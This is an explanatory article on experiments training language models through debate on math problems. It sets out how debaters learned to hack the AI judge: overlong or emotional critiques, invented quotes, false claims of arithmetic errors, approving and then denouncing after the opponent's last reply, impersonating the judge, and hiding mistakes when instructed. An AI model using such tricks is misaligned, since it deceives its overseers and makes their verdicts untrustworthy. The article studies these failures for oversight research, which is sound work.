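Kenton and colleagues paired each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob to see when the two roles stopped improving. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. They saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each player learns to beat the other's latest strategy and forgets how to beat older ones. But a comparison between neighbouring versions could miss a slow cycle.

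Tricks that work on a judge also seem to generalise to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the model trained on the true answers, it earned much higher rewards on the problems it had practised than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward, and the difference between the two gaps grew when Kenton and colleagues used only 20% of the training problems. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model could learn a trick from the few problems where it works best and then use it on all the others.

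### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The judge was biased towards long arguments. Bob also had the advantage of reading Alice's solution before writing, whereas Alice had to write a solution that would survive any objection. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

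If the judge rejected everything, Alice would stop learning, because right and wrong answers would both earn 0 and she would have no incentive to be right.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit his hidden reasoning. Alice's accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players in some way.

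The length limit also restricts honest criticism. Bob could explain the mistake about the lower limit in a few sentences because it was a single false assumption. If a flaw took 400 words to explain, he would have to leave out much of the explanation, and the judge might accept the flawed solution. Training would then reward Alice for making mistakes of that kind.

The limit didn't make Bob's style honest either. He still used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that Alice had made a catastrophic, irrefutable error. Kenton and colleagues otherwise accept Bob lying, but they consider this judge hacking and want to reduce it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

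### A weaker judge and debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Judge hacking then set in faster. Adding a critic slowed it, and letting Alice answer the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and Alice's rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with a critic. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

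The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. Bob often bluffed, inventing quotes from Alice or falsely accusing her of misreading the problem. Alice replied in capital letters and accused him in turn. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read her rebuttal than when it read only Bob's attack. Even an unpleasant exchange can help a judge if it draws attention to a step the judge can check.

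In another test, the prompt told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. Her accuracy started much lower, and she sometimes revealed her instructions. But training brought her to about the same peak as under the normal prompt, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This also happened without a critic, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The critic helped by making the judge harder to hack afterwards.

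Misleading instructions did more lasting damage to Bob than to Alice. When Bob was prompted to cause wrong verdicts and argued before the weakened judge, he was vague at first and often missed Alice's obvious mistakes. Later in training, he claimed to find arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge believed him. The judge's verdicts were less correlated with the truth as a result, although Alice's peak accuracy hardly fell. Alice's bad instructions made her lose, so training discouraged her from following them, but Bob's false claims helped him win.

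### Why comparing two solutions made hacking faster

Instead of adding a critic, Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two of the model's attempts at a problem, since a wrong solution might look less convincing beside a correct one. They gave 1 to the attempt the judge preferred and 0 to the other. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

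One likely reason is that in many pairs, both solutions are right or both are wrong. If each solution had an independent 70% chance of being right, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In that 58% of pairs, the two solutions would have the same target score, so no preference between them could be faithful. The judge would still have to pick a winner, and training would reinforce whatever made the winner more appealing. Real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, which makes such pairs even more common.

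The test was preliminary and didn't separate new problems from practised ones. But the same difficulty could affect any debate in which two debaters choose their own answers. If both reach the right answer, the reward for winning has to depend on something other than correctness.

Other simple remedies also failed. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to write her solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning. Allowing draws, or using a critic that didn't train, gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic.

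### A critic rewarded for the truth

Bob's reward stopped rising early in training. Perhaps he couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones, or perhaps he could but couldn't persuade the judge. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways.

In the first, Bob earned a reward for saying correctly whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the second, he earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what he wrote, and he improved only slowly.

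Bob could therefore learn to recognise the truth, but had trouble persuading the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too firmly to its initial assessment. The task was also harder than ordinary criticism, because Bob had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

Better debaters may not make up for a weak judge. A debater can have the correct answer and an incentive to convince the judge of it, and still fail. In that case, finding a judge who can follow the critic's objections may help more than training the critic for longer.

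### Rising accuracy alongside judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a concurrent 2026 experiment on mathematics problems. Its debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its judges included a much weaker model. The solutions became more accurate, as in the Google DeepMind study, but judge hacking got worse. With the weaker judge, the solutions ended up more accurate than without a critic.

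The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve of the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, after the other debater's last chance to reply.

Answers can improve even as verdicts get worse. In the earlier example, the model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. Suppose the critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is now mistaken about 375 answers, compared with 200 before training. But a right answer is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so a model that compares its attempts and repeats the successful ones will learn to answer correctly. If the judge instead accepted 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a right answer would have hardly any advantage. Training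 with a judge that is too harsh can therefore work better than training with one that is too lenient, as long as the harsh judge still accepts some right answers.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and its weakness was artificial because the experimenters had capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Gemini had more to learn about both solving and criticising. The length of the critiques is at least as plausible an explanation, because the Qwen critic could write several times as much as Bob, and Bob also overwhelmed the judge when he had no length limit.

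### Whether the critic has to train

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a cheaper substitute for training in 2026. It generated many solutions to each question and many critiques of each solution, then gave more weight to those that the judge scored best for their author. In this best-of-*n* method, a debater in effect draws *n* responses from a pool and keeps the winner. If the pool contains *N* responses, the one that ranks *k*th from the bottom has probability

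(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

of being kept. With a pool of 50, the best response has a 2% chance when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10.

The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming questions but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic generally helped, but choosing the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy overall. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate.

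This result can be right even though Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic was no better than none. Picking the best of ten responses only selects from what a model already writes, whereas training can teach Alice a new trick that works on the same critic in thousands of debates. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the solver has learned to exploit the ordinary one. It also warns that its method can't detect small improvements.

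A follow-up in the post's comments found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of a solution helped considerably, while picking the harshest critique added little in most cases. Much of a critic's value in this experiment may therefore have come from giving the judge several chances to notice a problem.

A critic can lead a judge to the right verdict with a wrong argument. In one example, a program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. For a centre with two neighbours, it returned 6, but the correct value is 5. A weak critic miscalculated and also got 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic got 4 and called this a definitive counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a success, even though the stronger critic's calculation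 was also wrong. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it couldn't work out the value itself.

### Training on questions without an answer key

Researchers use mathematics because they can check the results, but debate is meant for work they can't check, such as open-ended research. Failures on mathematics are likely to carry over, because a model that can fool a judge about problems with definite answers will probably find it easier to fool one when even experts disagree. This is a good reason not to train for long on an unassisted judge's approval of research plans.

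Successes carry over less well to questions such as whether a research direction is promising. The normal judge could solve two-thirds of its problems without help, and a critic could often point to one false line. A claim that a research direction is promising may contain no such line, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or plausible arguments on such questions. The weakened judge models this situation more closely, and it remained easier to hack even with a critic.

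Mathematics may have made debate look worse because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. Finding a flaw in the reasoning didn't show whether the answer was correct, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem. If the target criterion also covered the reasoning, a serious flaw would be enough to reject a solution.

A bigger obstacle is that the researchers used the true answers to design the training. In the debate runs, they never rewarded Alice for matching these answers, but they used them to measure accuracy, which is how they learned that unlimited critiques caused a collapse and short ones did not. Without an answer key, a developer would have to guess the right limit or reuse the one from mathematics. A hundred words may be enough to identify a bad step in algebra but far too few to explain a flaw in the design of a year-long experiment.

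Kenton and colleagues propose using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth while smaller models debate. Arnesen and colleagues used a second judge for a similar purpose and found that the consultants' tricks didn't transfer to it. A new judge can detect tricks that work on only one model. But if both judges overrate a confident tone, they will agree and both be wrong. The approach also wouldn't help with the most capable model, because no stronger judge exists.

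Developers could have spotted some warning signs without knowing the answer to any problem, such as Alice impersonating the judge or the judge's responses shrinking by five-sixths. They could also mix problems with known answers into the training and track the judge's correlation with the truth on those. A fall in that correlation would be a clear reason to stop, but a steady correlation would be weaker evidence that it was safe to continue, because a model could keep giving honest answers to the problems that resemble mathematics while learning to mislead the judge about the rest.
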